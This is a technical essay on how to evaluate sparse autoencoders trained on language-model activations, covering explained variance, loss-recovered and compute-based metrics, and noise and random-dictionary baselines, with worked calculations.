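OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries also show this dependence. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to length one before encoding it and computing the error, so that a few huge activations don't dominate. For the same dictionary, the ratio is 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the originals. Both conventions are valid, but explained variances computed under different conventions shouldn't be plotted on the same axis.

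No single correction works everywhere. Leaving out the first token of each text lowers PC1's share of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%, because the massive activations occur mainly on that token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same change leaves the share at 99.7%. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds about 94% of the variance at layer 12 but only 11% at the last layer. A curve can therefore make a sparse basis look much better at one layer than at another layer of the same network.

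Removing PC1 also leaves the other directions weighted by their variance. Whitening addresses this more thoroughly by rescaling the principal components to roughly equal variance. When Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on whitened Qwen activations, the error outside PC1 was 39.4% lower than for the standard design, but the total error was 2.4 times as high, so the whitened dictionary would look clearly worse on the usual plot.

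### Downstream loss and "loss recovered"

Explained variance is a poor guide to what matters for the network's predictions, so many researchers instead replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions and measure the downstream loss. This loss is usually cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave the token that came next. The increase over the network's normal loss shows how much the reconstructions worsen the network's predictions.

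Downstream loss is a different kind of evidence from explained variance because measuring it involves an intervention. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that statistics of a network's natural activations and outputs don't in general determine how the output would change if the activations were moved in a direction along which they never naturally varied.

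An increase of 0.1 or 0.4 nats is hard to judge in isolation, so researchers have often converted it into a score called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{normal}}$ is the loss of the unmodified network, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the whole activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does no better than zeros scores 0%.

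Almost any dictionary scores well on the fraction of loss recovered, because the score's reference point is the loss after replacing everything the network has computed up to some layer with zeros, which makes its predictions very poor. As an invented example, suppose that a network has a normal loss of 3.0 nats and a loss of 12.0 with zeros. A dictionary that raises the loss to 3.45 recovers $8.55/9 = 95\%$, but the extra 0.45 nats means that the network now gives the correct token, on a geometric average, only 64% of the probability it gave before. A much better dictionary, with a loss of 3.09, adds only a fifth as much loss but scores just four points higher, at 99%.

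The score also depends on the choice of reference. If the experimenter had replaced each activation with the average activation and found a loss of 6.0, the same two dictionaries would have scored 85% and 97%.

### Loss measured in training compute

Gao and colleagues criticized the zero reference for this reason and proposed a more demanding scale. Because language models improve with more training compute, the scale expresses the loss with the reconstruction in place as the training compute that a model of the same family would need to reach it. When Gao and colleagues put their dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, although the dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to the zero reference.

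These two results conflict less than they seem to, because loss falls slowly with compute, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a large reduction in compute. To continue the invented example, suppose that more training could remove 1.5 of the network's 3.0 nats of loss, and that each tenfold increase in compute shrinks this removable part by 11%. Going back to a tenth of the compute would then add about 0.19 nats, which corresponds to 98% loss recovered on the zero-reference scale.

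The compute figure seems the better guide to whether a reconstruction is "nearly complete", because it compares the damaged network with other working networks rather than one that barely functions. However, it requires a series of models with the same design, which few people outside the large developers have for frontier models. It is also the same for any two networks with the same loss, although a large network with an imperfect reconstruction inside it may fail on quite different text from a network that had less training.

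Avoiding the reference is simpler. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) divides the added loss by the normal loss, which in the invented example gives 15% for the worse dictionary and 3% for the better one. Delisle and Tan report the added loss directly. Replacing the activations at just one layer with reconstructions from their standard autoencoders added 0.08 to 0.24 nats, or about 2% to 8% of the normal loss.

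Even the plain increase in loss can miss changes, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the token that came next. Suppose a network gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.4 and 0.1. If the reconstruction swaps the last two probabilities, the loss on that token doesn't change. Researchers therefore also use the KL divergence, which compares all the probabilities before and after the replacement. It is zero only if they are identical, and in this example it is about 0.42 nats.

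Gao and colleagues found that among autoencoders with the same L0 but different widths, downstream damage falls regularly as squared error falls. But this relationship differs between designs. At an L0 of 128 in GPT-2, a TopK autoencoder did less damage than other designs with the same squared error. The damage must therefore depend partly on the error's direction as well as its size.

### Are reconstruction errors worse than random errors?

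In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 with either an autoencoder's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the real activation. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more, and Gurnee called the errors pathological, according to Lee and Heimersheim's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). The result raised the concern that the part the autoencoder leaves out matters more to the network than its size would indicate, so that explained variance would systematically overstate the quality of reconstructions.

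But it matters how the random direction is chosen. A direction drawn uniformly at random spreads its length over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations, while real activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. The network might be insensitive to most of what such a random error changes.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had tried more realistic perturbations, though not reconstruction errors, in their interim research report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). They moved a real activation either towards another real activation or towards an artificial one with the same average and overall spread as the real ones. The predictions changed sooner when the move was towards another real activation, which they took as a sign that the network is especially sensitive to directions made up of its own features.

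Lee and Heimersheim later noticed a flaw in this design. Moving from activation $x$ towards activation $y$ means adding a multiple of $y - x$, which removes part of $x$ as well as adding part of $y$. The removal accounted for much of the effect. When they replaced $y - x$ with $y_1 - y_2$, the difference between two activations unrelated to the starting point, real and artificial activations gave almost the same result. Heimersheim has since noted on the earlier report that he is less confident in its finding about sensitive directions.

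Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's comparison on about 2 million tokens. Reconstruction errors still did much more harm than evenly drawn random errors. The new perturbations, however, generally gave an average KL divergence close to that of the reconstructions, and at layer 6 the two were nearly the same for dictionaries with a range of L0 values. The match varied considerably from layer to layer, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. Engels and colleagues summarize the follow-up work as showing that the excess harm disappears, which somewhat overstates these results. The results also all come from one small model.

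The new comparison resolves the puzzle, but it doesn't much support the fourth premise, that the remainder is noise or features not yet learned. If the remainder were noise spread evenly over all directions, it should do as little harm as Gurnee's random errors. Instead, it does about as much harm as a perturbation of the same size built from ordinary activations. Features that the dictionary hasn't learned would explain this, but so would dense variation that no sparse dictionary could capture, because the artificial activations have no sparse structure and do just as much harm.

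*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives a more favourable picture of what the dictionary captures. The experiment moved activations towards other activations generated by the model, and then towards the reconstructions of those same activations. The paper reports that the network responded in almost the same way to both, though the sudden change in its output came slightly later on the way to a reconstruction. The reconstructions therefore lose some information but keep most of what the network reacts to in this test.

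### Training for downstream behaviour

If squared error is the wrong target, one can train the autoencoder on the network's output instead. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-2 in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They froze the network's weights, passed the reconstruction through the remaining layers, and trained the autoencoder to minimize the KL divergence between the original output probabilities and the resulting ones, plus the usual L1 penalty. The loss had no term for the distance between the reconstruction and the activation.

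At the same L0, this end-to-end method increased prediction loss less than 45% as much as ordinary autoencoders did. Giving the ordinary autoencoders a wider dictionary or twice as much training data didn't noticeably narrow the gap. The end-to-end method took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

Braun and colleagues worried that the reconstruction might produce the right output in the wrong way, for example by exploiting a transformation in a later layer that the network normally uses for another purpose. There was some evidence of this, because the activations in every later layer were much further from the original ones than with an ordinary autoencoder. So they also trained a third kind of autoencoder to match the output while keeping the activations in later layers close to their original values. The table compares three autoencoders of roughly equal downstream quality, all placed before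 layer 6.

| Training target | L0 | Latents in use | Added loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation at this layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Final output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Final output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The third kind kept most of the benefit and followed nearly the same path as the ordinary autoencoder through the last layers. It was still worse at reconstructing layer 6, as expected, since its training didn't reward that. For the same layer of the same network, the ordinary autoencoder therefore scores better on the plot of explained variance, and the two end-to-end ones on the plot of downstream loss.

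The directions of their latents also differ. In an ordinary dictionary, latents tend to have close neighbours, which can happen when training splits one general latent into several similar, more specific ones. The average cosine between a latent's direction and its nearest neighbour's was 0.17 higher in the ordinary dictionary than in the one trained only on the output, and 0.04 higher than in the third kind. Braun and colleagues also found a direction that had little effect on the output. The ordinary dictionary represented it faithfully, but the third kind left it out. This is a small real example of Chughtai and Bushnaq's distinction between features of the activations and features of the model.

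Braun and colleagues defend the end-to-end method on the grounds that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible. That is a good argument for preferring one dictionary over another, but it doesn't establish that the preferred dictionary lists the features the network really uses. Their measurements at later layers give reason for doubt, and they also report that the directions learned from the output alone aren't robust to a change in the random starting values.

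Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along single latent directions of three kinds and measured the effect on predictions. They expected the end-to-end directions to have the largest effect, but at a similar L0, those trained only on the output had the smallest. The comparison may not be fair, because at equal L0 an end-to-end dictionary accounts for more of the network's performance. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the end-to-end directions are spread too evenly through the space, which could be an undesirable side effect of the training.

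They also found how end-to-end reconstructions can be so far from the activation yet do so little damage to the predictions. When they progressively lengthened an ordinary reconstruction error, its effect on the predictions grew much like that of a realistic perturbation. The effect of the end-to-end errors stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose sharply. (Two actual activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average.) End-to-end training had apparently moved the error into directions where it has little effect on the predictions until it exceeds a certain size.

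Downstream loss also depends on which outputs the reconstructions are meant to preserve. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) uses two dictionaries trained on KL divergence as baselines. In both, reconstructions replace the activations in a middle stretch of text. One is trained to preserve the predictions within that stretch, and the other to preserve the predictions in the text that follows. Giving a latent to a direction that helps only with the next word could therefore improve the first dictionary's loss without improving the second's.

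The choice of training target affects L0 as well as the learned directions. If L0 at a given quality of fit measured how many features are active in a typical activation, it shouldn't depend much on how researchers trained the autoencoder. In Braun and colleagues' experiment, autoencoders trained on activations from the same layer reached almost the same downstream loss with an L0 of 69 for one target and 27 for another. At least one of those numbers is not a count of GPT-2's active features, and neither curve is evidence that the other number is.

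## How well a sparse code fits data with no sparse structure

The argument's second premise is that a sparse code would fit neural activations less well if they had no sparse basis. Part of this can be checked on the simplest data with no sparse basis, which is random noise with the same variance in every direction. For this noise, one can calculate an upper limit on the variance that any dictionary of a given width and L0 can explain. That limit is surprisingly high at the widths and L0 values in current use.

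### The advantage of choosing latents

If an activation points in a uniformly random direction in $d$ dimensions, a reconstruction from $k$ dictionary directions fixed in advance captures $k/d$ of its squared length on average. With 160 directions in 2,304 dimensions, that is about 7%.

A sparse autoencoder selects its directions based on the activation. An autoencoder of width $m$ has $\binom{m}{k}$ possible sets of $k$ latents, or about $10^{494}$ sets for 160 latents out of 73,728. Most of these sets capture about 7% of the activation's squared length, but there are so many that a few will capture far more by chance.

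Write $r$ for $k/d$. The probability that one particular set captures at least a share $c$, where $c$ is larger than $r$, is roughly

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d}{2}\left[r\ln\frac{r}{c} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-c}\right]\right)$$

The probability that at least one set does so can't be larger than the sum of the probabilities for all the sets. This is called the union bound. The sum drops below one once $c$ passes the value at which

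$$\ln\binom{m}{k} = \frac{d}{2}\left[r\ln\frac{r}{c} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-c}\right]$$

Above that value, the probability that any set of latents is good enough quickly becomes very small, so the solution for $c$ is effectively an upper bound on explained variance.

The Gemma-2-2B dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained are a realistic example, with $d = 2{,}304$, $m = 73{,}728$ and $k = 160$. For these sizes, the left side is about 1,138. Dividing by 1,152 leaves 0.988 for the square brackets, which gives $c \approx 0.73$. Choosing the latents could therefore raise the explained variance of pure noise from 7% to as much as 73%.

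A smaller example has $d = 100$, $m = 3{,}200$ and $k = 20$. The left side is about 119, so the brackets must equal 2.38 and $c$ is about 0.97. Korznikov and colleagues used these sizes in a synthetic test where three designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but found almost none of the true features. Those scores are well below the ceiling of about 97% for noise.

The table gives the ceiling for several L0 values and a rough estimate of what a simple encoder would achieve. All the figures are original calculations for equal-variance noise, not published measurements.

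| Dimension | Width | L0 | Latents fixed in advance | Random dictionary, simple encoder | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,304 | 73,728 | 80 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 2,304 | 73,728 | 160 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 2,304 | 73,728 | 320 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.97 |

The simple encoder scores every latent once, keeps the $k$ with the highest positive scores and then chooses the strengths that best reconstruct the activation. In the second row, each of the 160 latents it keeps captures about 10/2,304 of the activation's squared length by itself, ten times the average for a random direction. These shares add up to 0.69, but together the latents capture only about 0.43, because they all point partly towards the activation and so overlap with one another.

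An encoder can't reach this ceiling in practice. It would have to search all $10^{494}$ sets to find the best one, and the union bound doesn't guarantee that any dictionary has a best set that good. The formula also allows negative coefficients, which an autoencoder's latents can't have. For a random dictionary, requiring positive coefficients lowers the ceiling in the second row from 0.73 to about 0.70. A trained autoencoder would therefore probably score between 0.4 and 0.7 on equal-variance noise of this size, and finding the exact score would take an experiment.

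The null curve rises smoothly with L0. Huben and colleagues also found smooth curves for real activations. They took the lack of a "knee" as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose activations into a sparse basis, but said that confirming this would take many more experiments. However, a true sparse basis can also give a smooth curve, as in the earlier example with unequal features.

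### A published bound for any dictionary

In the signal-processing literature, Akçakaya and Tarokh prove a closely related bound in *Performance Bounds on Sparse Representations Using Redundant Frames*, a lower limit on the average error that holds for every dictionary. Around each subspace that $L$ of the $M$ dictionary vectors can span, they draw a "generalized cap", the set of unit vectors within a certain distance of the subspace. If the caps together have too little area to cover the sphere, some unit vectors must lie further than that distance from every subspace. Adding up the areas gives the error limit.

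Their result is for complex vectors, so it doesn't apply unchanged to activations, which are real. A complex vector of dimension 2,304 has 4,608 real coordinates, so the same number of subsets has to cover a much larger space, and the factor $d/2$ in the formula above becomes $d$. Putting the Gemma sizes into their formula for large dimensions gives a ceiling of about 0.54, which would be almost 0.2 too low for real activations.

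### Sparse codes for pure noise

One might still suspect that a sparse sum is an unnatural way to describe noise, and that noise would therefore always pay a heavy price for being forced into this form. Information theory shows that it need not. Shannon's rate–distortion theory says how many bits a code needs to describe data to within a given error. For Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and a permitted mean squared error of $D$, the minimum is

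$$R = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D} \text{ bits per number}$$

An FVU of 0.25, for example, takes at least one bit for each number in the vector.

Venkataramanan, Joseph and Tatikonda (2012), in *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression*, studied a code that closely resembles a sparse dictionary. It uses a matrix of random Gaussian numbers, whose columns serve as the dictionary directions. The columns are divided into $L$ sections of $M$ columns each. To encode a vector, the encoder tries every way of picking one column from each section, adds the picked columns with the same fixed coefficient, and keeps the combination whose sum is closest to the vector. Recording which column it picked in each section takes $L\log_2 M$ bits.

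They proved that this code reaches Shannon's limit on Gaussian noise when the permitted FVU is below about 0.2. Venkataramanan and Tatikonda (2014), in *The Rate-Distortion Function and Excess-Distortion Exponent of Sparse Regression Codes*, extended the proof to every level of error. The noise contains no features and nobody fitted the dictionary to it, yet no code can describe the noise in fewer bits at the same error. An efficient sparse code is therefore not a sign that the source is sparse.

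With a dictionary of about the Gemma width, split into 160 sections of 460 columns, the encoder's choices take about 1,415 bits, or 0.61 bits for each of 2,304 numbers. At Shannon's limit, a code of that size would explain 57% of the variance of pure noise, even though it specifies only which latents are active, all at the same strength. It could explain more if the strengths could vary.

These theorems don't guarantee 57% at this width. They describe the limit of very long vectors, and they require exhaustive search and very wide sections. For an FVU of 0.1 at close to the optimal rate, the condition in the 2012 theorem requires more than $L^{11}$ columns in each section, far more than any autoencoder has. The theorems therefore refute the principle that only sparse sources have efficient sparse codes, but they don't determine how high the null curve is for a particular dictionary.

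Venkataramanan and colleagues also show that a code designed for Gaussian noise compresses nearly any other source of the same or lower variance to within the same error. They cite a theorem by Lapidoth that a random Gaussian codebook can't do better on a structured source than on Gaussian noise with the same variance. If this carries over to sparse dictionaries, a random dictionary would get much the same score whether or not the data had structure, and only a dictionary fitted to the data could benefit from the structure.

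### Why equal variance is too weak a null

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which makes them easier to compress. The standard way to exploit this is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the first $k$ principal components. No other fixed set of $k$ directions explains more of the variance. PCA is a dense method because it uses the same $k$ directions for every activation, and it makes no assumption about sparsity.

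Suppose 160 principal components hold 90% of the variance of Gaussian data in 2,304 dimensions. A dictionary with 320 latents, two in opposite directions for each component, then explains 90% of the variance with an L0 of 160. This exceeds the 73% ceiling for equal-variance noise, even though the data are pure noise and every activation uses all 160 components.

Massive activations can raise the score in the same way. Delisle and Tan report a vision model in which one direction holds 96% of the variance. An autoencoder with an L0 of 32 has a total FVU of 0.013 on this model. When they added extra "register" tokens to absorb the very large values, that direction's share fell to 4% in one version. The total FVU rose to 0.41, while the FVU outside the largest direction rose only from 0.34 to 0.43.

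Unequal variance affects the comparison with the ceiling even after removing the largest direction, PC1. For the dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained on language models, which have four latents per dimension and an L0 of 64, the formula gives a ceiling of 68% of the variance in GPT-2 and 36% in Gemma-2-2B. Outside PC1, the dictionaries explain 86% and 79%, so these activations are not equal-variance noise. But in Gemma, the 64 most useful principal components for each token explain 57%, well above the 36% ceiling for a dictionary with four times as many directions. A dictionary could therefore exceed the ceiling because the variance is unequal.

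The trained dictionaries also beat these principal components, which is better evidence but doesn't test the Gaussian alternative. The autoencoder has more directions to choose from than PCA does, and the earlier calculation shows how much this choice can improve the fit even on data with no structure.

### Surrogate data with the same covariance

A fairer null would keep the unequal variances and remove everything else. The covariance matrix records how much the activations vary in each direction and how their coordinates vary together. A researcher can measure the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the real activations and then generate artificial ones:

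$$x_{\text{surrogate}} = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2} g$$

Here $g$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian variables. The surrogate data have no sparse features, but they have the same principal components as the real activations, with the same variance along each, so PCA with a fixed $k$ gives the same score on both. The researcher would train the same autoencoder design on both datasets, with the same width, sample size and L0 values, and plot the two frontiers together.

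If the two curves coincided, the reconstruction scores would give no reason to prefer a sparse basis over a Gaussian with the measured covariance. A large gap would count against the Gaussian, but it could have explanations other than a sparse basis. A Gaussian is the hardest case to compress for a given covariance, and a dictionary can exploit almost any departure from it. For example, a dictionary would also reconstruct activations on a circle or in a few tight clusters better than their Gaussian surrogates.

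Massive activations would need separate treatment. The surrogate would spread their variance over all its samples, so it would clearly differ from the real data for a reason unrelated to sparse features. Removing the tokens with extreme activations before measuring the covariance would avoid this.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published this test for the sparsity–reconstruction curve of a language model's activations. Heimersheim and Mendel measured GPT-2's sensitivity to different directions using artificial activations close to this kind of surrogate, but they used them to perturb the network, not to train autoencoders. Two other studies come closer to this test.

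In the first, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, asked directly whether language-model activations fit a sparse linear model better than control data do. They used a sparse coding algorithm instead of an autoencoder, and they scored the result by a normalized loss:

$$\text{normalized loss} = \frac{\text{squared error} + \lambda \times \text{sum of strengths}}{\lambda \times \text{largest strength}}$$

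with each quantity averaged over the activations. If the reconstruction is perfect and every activation has $k$ features of equal strength, the score is $k$. A lower score means a sparser fit.

In tests on synthetic data, done before it was applied to language models, the measure separated sparse sums of random directions from three kinds of data without such structure: Gaussian noise, noise with the same random directions but widely varying lengths, and vectors whose coordinates are random signs. The plain count of non-zero coefficients (L0) overestimated the true number of features and did not reliably distinguish the sparse sums from the noise with varying lengths.

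Deng and colleagues then measured token embeddings from BERT, TinyStories and GPT models. These are the vectors that represent each token before a model's first layer. All the embeddings scored much lower than a standard Gaussian. In four BERT models, every later layer also counted as sparse, and the first and last layers were the sparsest. Deng and colleagues conclude that sparse sums model the activations significantly better than they model the control data.

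The result is evidence against equal-variance noise. But all the controls had the same variance in every direction, so it doesn't rule out a Gaussian with unequal variances. Such a Gaussian behaves as though it had fewer dimensions, and should also score lower than a standard one.

They also report that their measure levels off once the true number of active features exceeds about 20 in 256 dimensions. They warn that it may do worse when there are far more features than dimensions, because the sparse data then look approximately Gaussian. This problem would affect any Gaussian null, so if a real network has very many features, a small gap between its activations and the surrogates would not show that the features are absent.

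Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared whole sparsity–reconstruction curves for autoencoders trained on synthetic sparse data and on a Gaussian control with the same mean and standard deviation. At a given explained variance, the codes for the sparse data were much sparser. The gap was smaller when they repeated the comparison with 300-dimensional GloVe word embeddings.

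The GloVe result is the closest published version of the surrogate test. It suggests that real word vectors have some structure that Gaussian noise lacks, but less of it than the synthetic data. The result comes from a single training seed, and the horizontal axis is based on the sizes of the scores rather than L0. Heap and colleagues describe the controls as matching the mean and variance, which is weaker than matching the full covariance, so the gap between the word vectors and the noise might shrink further with a full match.

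They also fed random Gaussian vectors into trained Pythia language models in place of the token embeddings. Autoencoders trained on the resulting activations often explained far less of the variance than usual. The researchers suggest that Gaussian vectors are the hardest to reconstruct because they are the least structured. But this control changes the network's input, so the activations at later layers may not have the same covariance as those from real text. The lower scores could again come partly from a flatter distribution of variance.

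Another kind of experiment also supports building null data from real activations. Engels and colleagues used synthetic activations to check their method for analysing an autoencoder's error. The check worked when they built the activations from the autoencoder's own latents, but failed when they used sparse sums of random directions, even with no added noise. This did not surprise them, because others had already found that random vectors are a poor substitute for language-model activations.

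### Counting bits instead of latents

Plotting error against L0 also makes the comparison between sparse and dense codes uneven. A PCA code with 160 numbers always uses the same components, whereas a sparse code with 160 numbers must also specify which latents they belong to. Specifying 160 latents out of 73,728 takes $\log_2\binom{73{,}728}{160}$, or about 1,640 bits, which L0 does not count.

If each active latent's strength takes another 7 bits, the full description is about 2,760 bits long. The same number of bits could describe 345 principal components at 8 bits each, with the extra bit recording the sign. So a plot against L0 compares 160 latents with 160 components, while a plot against bits would compare 160 latents with 345 components. Better coding could shorten both descriptions, for example by using fewer bits for components that vary little, or shorter codes for latents that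 are often active.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing autoencoders by description length instead of L0. They imagine sending the activations to a friend who has the decoder. The best autoencoder is the one with the shortest messages among those that meet a fixed limit on error. They give a simple upper bound on the length of a message:

$$\text{description length} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

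where $B$ is the number of bits for each strength and $m$ is the width. The sender must also transmit the dictionary, but only once, so this cost matters little over a large sample. The bound names the latents in order, which the receiver doesn't need. For the Gemma sizes it allows about 2,590 bits for the names, where 1,640 are enough.

Description length removes the reward for endlessly widening a dictionary to lower L0, because identifying each active latent takes more bits in a wider dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate this with two features, A and B, each either on or off. A dictionary can have one latent for each feature, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The second option has the lower L0 if the features ever occur together, but its description length depends on how often they do.

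For instance, suppose two features are each on 10% of the time. If they are independent, both are on 1% of the time. The dictionary with three latents then lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, but the average description grows from 0.94 to 0.95 bits. If both are on 8% of the time, the average description shrinks to 0.69 bits, so the combined latent is worth adding.

They also trained autoencoders on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Wide dictionaries with a low L0 had latents that resembled whole digits. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 had latents for small fragments, which at the extreme began to look like the dense components that PCA might produce. The autoencoders that gave the shortest descriptions were between these two and had latents for pen strokes. At equal error on MNIST, a moderately sparse code was therefore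 shorter than a denser one, although the densest code in the comparison still came from an autoencoder, not from PCA.

As an illustration for language models, the paper applies its formula to an open GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. The result is 1,405 bits per activation, compared with 5,376 bits for sending all 768 numbers at 7 bits each. At the other extreme, the paper considers a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens and reports 13,993 bits. It seems to have reached that figure by multiplying the two terms that its formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the sparse code needs but much closer.

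Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that such compression is possible because the true features are sparse. They acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, since the sparse code explains only 93% of the variance while the other two are exact. This allowance for error matters a great deal, because even Gaussian noise with equal variance in all 768 dimensions, which has no structure, needs only about 1,473 bits under an ideal code at the same FVU of 0.07, by Shannon's formula. The sparse code's 1,405 bits is less than 5% below that. Recording which latents are active, but not their order, reduces the sparse code to about 1,100 bits, a larger saving.

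The limit for noise is lower still when the variances are unequal, because an ideal code then uses bits only for directions whose variance exceeds a threshold. If one direction held 96.9% of the variance, as Delisle and Tan measured in GPT-2, a Gaussian with that covariance could reach an FVU of 0.07 with fewer than three bits, because a coarse value for that one direction would be enough. The published 93% may rest on activations prepared differently, so this calculation does not directly evaluate the dictionary. It does mean that a description length is hard to interpret without the covariance of the activations it describes. It would be more informative to compare how many bits a sparse code and a well-designed PCA code need to reach the same error outside the largest directions.

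## Random dictionaries and random networks as baselines

The scores for noise in the previous section are mostly estimates for idealised data. Researchers have also measured what a sparse code can achieve without the right structure, by randomising either the dictionary or the network itself and training the autoencoder as usual. A random dictionary applied to real activations shows how much of the score depends on learning the directions. A random network produces different activations, so it comes closer to testing the second premise, that data without a sparse basis would fit less well.

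### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions of each autoencoder alongside the normal one, on the same data in the same order:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. The encoder still learns when each latent should be active and how strongly.
- The Frozen Encoder keeps random values for the weights that decide what each latent responds to. Only the thresholds and the decoder directions learn.
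- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets the directions learn, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. After every training step, the procedure moves any direction that has turned too far back to the limit.

The random directions were drawn either uniformly over all directions or from a Gaussian with the covariance of real activations. With the Gaussian, more latents point in the directions where the activations vary most.

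The experiments used 500 million tokens of web text and covered layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160. The FVU columns are calculated from the published explained variance.

| Version | Explained variance | FVU | FVU relative to trained | Probing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
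| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.148 | 1.0 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.215 | 1.5 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder, covariance | 0.570 | 0.430 | 2.9 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.570 | 3.9 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen Encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.525 | 3.5 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The Frozen Decoders, which use random directions, have an explained variance of 0.57, compared with 0.85 for the trained dictionary. They leave three to four times as much of the variance unexplained as the trained dictionary does, and 3.9 to 5.3 times as much at layer 19.

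We can predict the uniform Frozen Decoder's score without knowing anything about Gemma. A uniformly random dictionary has no preferred directions, so on average it fits any activation as well as any other of the same length. It should therefore score the same on real activations as on equal-variance noise, if its encoder selects latents equally well for both. The rough estimate for noise with this dimension, width and L0 was 0.43, and the measured score is 0.430. The exact match is partly luck, since the other uniform Frozen Decoders on Gemma scored between 0.404 and 0.457. For Llama-3-8B, the same calculation gives about 0.31, while Korznikov and colleagues measured 0.268 with BatchTopK and 0.291 with JumpReLU.

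Choosing 160 latents out of 73,728 is enough to get about half of the trained dictionary's 0.852 on any data. Drawing the directions from the right covariance adds another 0.14, and learning adds the remaining 0.28. The gain from learning isn't necessarily evidence of sparse features. A dictionary trained on Gaussian data with the same covariance would also beat a random one, because training could place its latents more efficiently than random sampling does.

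Massive activations probably didn't inflate these scores much. If one direction had accounted for 78% of the variance, as Delisle and Tan found in their Gemma-2-2B data, most directions drawn from the covariance would have pointed roughly along it, and the Frozen Decoder should have explained at least that much.

### How random is a soft-frozen dictionary?

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the baseline closest to full training. It explains about as much variance as a fully trained autoencoder of the original ReLU design, even though its dictionary is held near its random start. Anyone who treats the ReLU score as evidence of feature directions therefore has to explain this match.

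But "near" is generous here. A latent at the limit has the direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it. Training chooses $u$ freely. The random part accounts for 64% of the direction's squared length, which leaves 36% free to learn, and the latent can turn by up to 37 degrees.

That is a lot of freedom in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature, and several latents together can get closer. If ten latents tilt as far as they can towards the same feature and are active at equal strength, their random parts mostly cancel, and their sum has a cosine of about 0.92 with the feature.

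Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 latents can reach a given feature's exact direction is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the good performance must come from combining nearly fixed random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments". But a turn of 37 degrees isn't vanishingly small, and the calculation rules out only exact alignment, so latents could still partially align with features.

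They also tried stricter limits:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Share of squared length free to learn | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (fully trained) | 100% | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (Frozen Decoder, uniform) | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

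Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little the probing and editing scores fall between 0.80 and 0.95. The last two rows are at least as informative. Freeing 10% of each direction's squared length raises explained variance from 0.430 to 0.691, which closes more than 60% of the gap between a random dictionary and a trained one.

The reconstruction score depends heavily on learning, but a dictionary can still score well without any latent pointing along a feature. This weakens the third premise of the argument from the curve (that the dictionary is the true one) more than it weakens the second.

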